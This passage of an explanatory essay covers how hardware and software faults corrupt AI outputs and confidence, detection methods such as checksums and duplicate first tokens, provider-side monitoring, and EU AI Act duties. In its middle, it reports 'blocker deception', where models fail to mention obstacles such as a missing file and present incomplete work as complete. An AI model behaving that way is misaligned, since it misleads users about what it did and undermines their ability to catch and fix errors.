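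A language model's confidence usually comes from the same numbers as its answer, so a fault can corrupt both together. In the earlier example, "table" had a score of 2 and "desk" a score of 1, which gave "table" a probability of 73%. Suppose a flipped bit adds 6 to the score for "desk". Its probability is now

$$\frac{e^7}{e^7 + e^2} \approx 99.3\%$$

EarSpeak gives the wrong word, and it is more confident than it was about the right one. A flip could also lower confidence, but Saira can't count on that. If it reduced the score for "table" from 2 to 1, the two words would be tied at 50%, and a confidence display would warn her.

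Bugs in the software around the model can have the same effect. If that software dropped the most probable token, as in Claude's compiler bug, "desk" would become certain. If a camera fault changes the picture before it reaches the model, the model may classify the altered picture with justified confidence.

Asking for a rating afterwards is somewhat safer, because the model computes it in a separate step. If the flipped bit affected only the original answer, the model may rate "desk" as unlikely. But a fault in the picture, the weights or the server will probably affect the rating too.

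### Stopping instead of guessing

Naeem and Hauser recommend obvious failures, but a shutdown is obvious to Saira only if she can tell it from the silence that means the path is clear. A faint tick every few seconds would help, because she would notice if it stopped. Engineers use the same idea in a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when its program stops sending a regular signal. But a tick shows only that the device is running, and the device can tick normally while misidentifying a table as a desk.

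EarSpeak must detect a wrong word to flag it, and any detector will also flag some correct words. Suppose the detector catches 80% of the wrong words and flags 5% of the correct ones. With 50 words a day and a failure rate of 1%, Saira would get about 12 justified warnings and 74 false ones a month.

A flagged word has only a 14% chance of being wrong, but that is well above the 3.2% at which she should stop relying on the device, so she does better to give up the flagged words than to trust them. A rarer fault needs a detector with fewer false alarms. If the company cut the failure rate to 0.1% and kept the same detector, a flagged word would have only a 1.6% chance of being wrong, and she would do better to ignore the warnings.

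How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what the device does next. If EarSpeak says "perhaps a table", Saira only has to take a moment to check. But if it shuts down for a minute while she is in the middle of a road, the false alarm may be more dangerous than most wrong words.

Sometimes the system has already run into a clear problem and only needs to tell the user. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

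Suppose someone asks an agent to total twelve monthly sales reports, and the October file is missing. If the agent mentions this, the user can find the file in a minute. If it totals the other eleven and presents the result as the year's sales, an ordinary, easily repaired fault becomes a silent failure. It may also look random to the user, because the agent handled the same job correctly the year before.

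OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its programming tool, substantially reduce these omissions. The software around the model could provide a stronger safeguard by reporting the missing file itself, because the user would then see the warning even if the model omitted it. The model would still have to report problems that the software can't recognise, such as a file that opens normally but contains the wrong month.

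Artificial Analysis found a related weakness in GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. No obstacle had blocked the model there, but in both cases readers can't easily see that something is missing.

### Checks inside the machine

Hardware faults are the easiest kind to catch without involving the user, because a computer can often check its own arithmetic.

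Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that record whether certain groups of the original bits contain an odd or even number of ones. If one of the original bits flips, several groups no longer match their records. The combination of mismatched groups shows which bit flipped, so the memory can flip it back. A common version adds 8 bits to every 64, which is enough to repair one flip and detect two.

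Huang and colleagues note that some GPUs and some of the memory inside the chips lack full error correction. Error correction also does not catch wrong calculations. Xia and colleagues consider these harder to detect than damaged storage because a passing error leaves no faulty part to find.

A checksum can catch such an error. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, for example:

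$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5 & 6\\ 7 & 8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19 & 22\\ 43 & 50\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of the left-hand matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying this pair by the second matrix gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which are also the column totals of the result. If a fault turned the 43 into 47, the first column would add up to 66 instead of 62, and the computer would detect the error. In practice, the comparison has to allow for rounding, so very small errors get through, but these usually do little harm.

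Checking every multiplication would slow the model down, mainly by adding memory traffic, and would require engineers to rewrite a lot of code. Huang and colleagues therefore checked only the operations whose output is no longer than their input. An operation that shrinks the data concentrates an error that an expanding operation would dilute across many numbers. In the last block of Phi-3.5-mini, faults in the operation that shrinks the data most lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 76.8%. The selective checksums protected about 31% of the multiplication work and recovered between 80% and 90% of the accuracy lost to faults.

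Their other check generates the first token of the answer twice. If the two tokens differ, the system discards the work and starts again. This caught 82% of the faults that would have lowered accuracy and made users wait only 3.4% longer for the first token. The check suits a model that always takes the most probable token, since random sampling could make the tokens differ even without a fault.

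Most of the faults it missed had a common cause. The model processes the question once, stores the intermediate results, and uses them to compute both copies of the first token. If a fault corrupts the stored results, both copies can be the same wrong token. As with voting, the comparison checks only the work that the system repeats.

Protection can also cost more than the faults it prevents. Huang and colleagues tried doing the most vulnerable calculations in whole numbers, which tolerate flipped bits better. On the ARC science questions, this raised Phi's accuracy with a fault from 81.8% to 83.0%, but lowered it without a fault from 85.2% to 84.4%. The change would improve the average only if about 39% of requests contained a fault:

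$$\frac{85.20-84.39}{(85.20-84.39)+(83.01-81.76)} \approx 0.39$$

If the rate is anywhere near one request in 400 million, users would get worse answers. Even the 3.4% delay from generating the first token a second time is hard to justify in an ordinary chatbot, though it could be sensible for a system whose mistakes might kill someone.

Operators could instead look for the few defective chips that cause most of these errors. Testing chips with ordinary calculations is slow. A chip that gives one wrong output in 1,090 hours has about a 0.1% chance of failing a one-hour test, and a 95% chance of catching it would require about 136 days of testing. Tests that vary the voltage and temperature may provoke the fault sooner.

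Protection is more worthwhile during training, because faults are more frequent there and the damage can last. Xia and colleagues designed a system called TrainSDC that checks the queries and keys most closely, since faults there do the most lasting harm. It calculates them twice and compares a short digital fingerprint of each result. For other calculations, it compares the machines, which all hold the same weights at each step. If the numbers on one machine suddenly grow much faster than on the rest, that machine is probably faulty, and the system repeats the step. On two small models, the protected training stayed close to fault-free training and took 1.65% to 6.76% longer.

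### What a provider can see and a user can't

Software faults are harder to catch this way, because a computer can carry out a buggy instruction perfectly. But a company that serves millions of people can detect a fault that is too rare for any one user to notice.

Suppose a bug spoils 0.1% of answers. Someone who asks 20 questions a day gets one bad answer every 50 days on average. If they recognise one bad answer in five, it will take about two years for them to have a 95% chance of noticing one. A provider that answers ten million questions a day gives about 10,000 bad answers on the first day.

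The provider still has to find them. Suppose users press a "bad answer" button after 0.5% of ordinary answers and 20% of spoiled ones. On a normal day, the provider gets 50,000 reports. The bug adds 1,950, about nine times the typical variation from chance. But complaints also rise and fall for other reasons, such as holidays or news stories, so staff could easily overlook a 4% increase.

The increase becomes obvious if the provider compares reports across groups of servers. Suppose there are ten equal groups, and all the bad answers come from one of them. That group would get 6,950 reports while each of the others got about 5,000. A holiday would affect all ten groups alike, so it couldn't explain the difference. The server that handled a request is part of the hidden condition $z$ for the user, but the provider can record it and so find a very clear pattern in a fault that looks random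 to anyone outside.

This depends on somebody making the comparison. Anthropic had far more data than any of its users in August 2025 and still took weeks to diagnose its faults. Users also can't report faults they don't recognise. If nobody can tell that "desk" is wrong, nobody will report it, however many users there are. A company can also turn the reports it does receive into tests for its next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on how the model performs in cases that users flagged.

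Providers can look for faults without relying on users by sending their own live servers questions with known answers. If the servers are deterministic, for instance because they use batch-invariant kernels, any change in an answer is suspicious. About 3,000 test questions, a tiny addition to ten million requests, then give a 95% chance of seeing at least one error from a fault that affects 0.1% of answers. If rounding noise already changes 2.5% of the answers, as changes in load did for one model on school mathematics, the provider has to detect a rise from 2.5% to 2.6%. That takes about 150,000 questions, or about fifty times as many, for an 80% chance of success with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

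The programmer Simon Willison made a similar point in August 2025 about open models, which many companies offer from their own servers. The same model can perform differently depending on which company runs it, and mistakes in how a company handles calls to outside tools can be especially hard to diagnose. Willison wanted a standard set of tests that any provider or customer could run, but noted that this would be easy only if models reliably gave the same output for the same input.

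A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing an index that compares such services with a copy of the model on its own servers. Services may fall short because they compress the model or use faster code, and "sometimes they simply ship bugs". The index averages three tests. In one, each service answers the same 25 questions 25 times, and the *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists cut-off inputs and empty responses among the reasons for failure.

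Repeating the questions averages out much of the run-to-run noise, so the index should reveal a service that is noticeably worse than it should be. The index is far too small to detect a 0.1% fault, and repeating the 25 questions won't expose a bug that none of them triggers. Outsiders can't run this comparison on Claude or GPT-6.2, because it requires a copy of the weights.

### The duty under European law

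Some of these measures will be legally required in the European Union. Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It requires them to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur in the system or its surroundings. It suggests technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. It also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, consistent performance throughout the system's life, and instructions that state how accurate the system is.

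The article sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require providers to make failures predictable. A device that fails only on glass tables and one that fails at random could both have a stated accuracy of 99%. A separate article on monitoring after sale may help more with faults that have no pattern, because it requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform in use.

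An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk under the Act unless its provider intends it for a high-risk purpose. EarSpeak might count as high-risk if EU law treated it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale.

Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.
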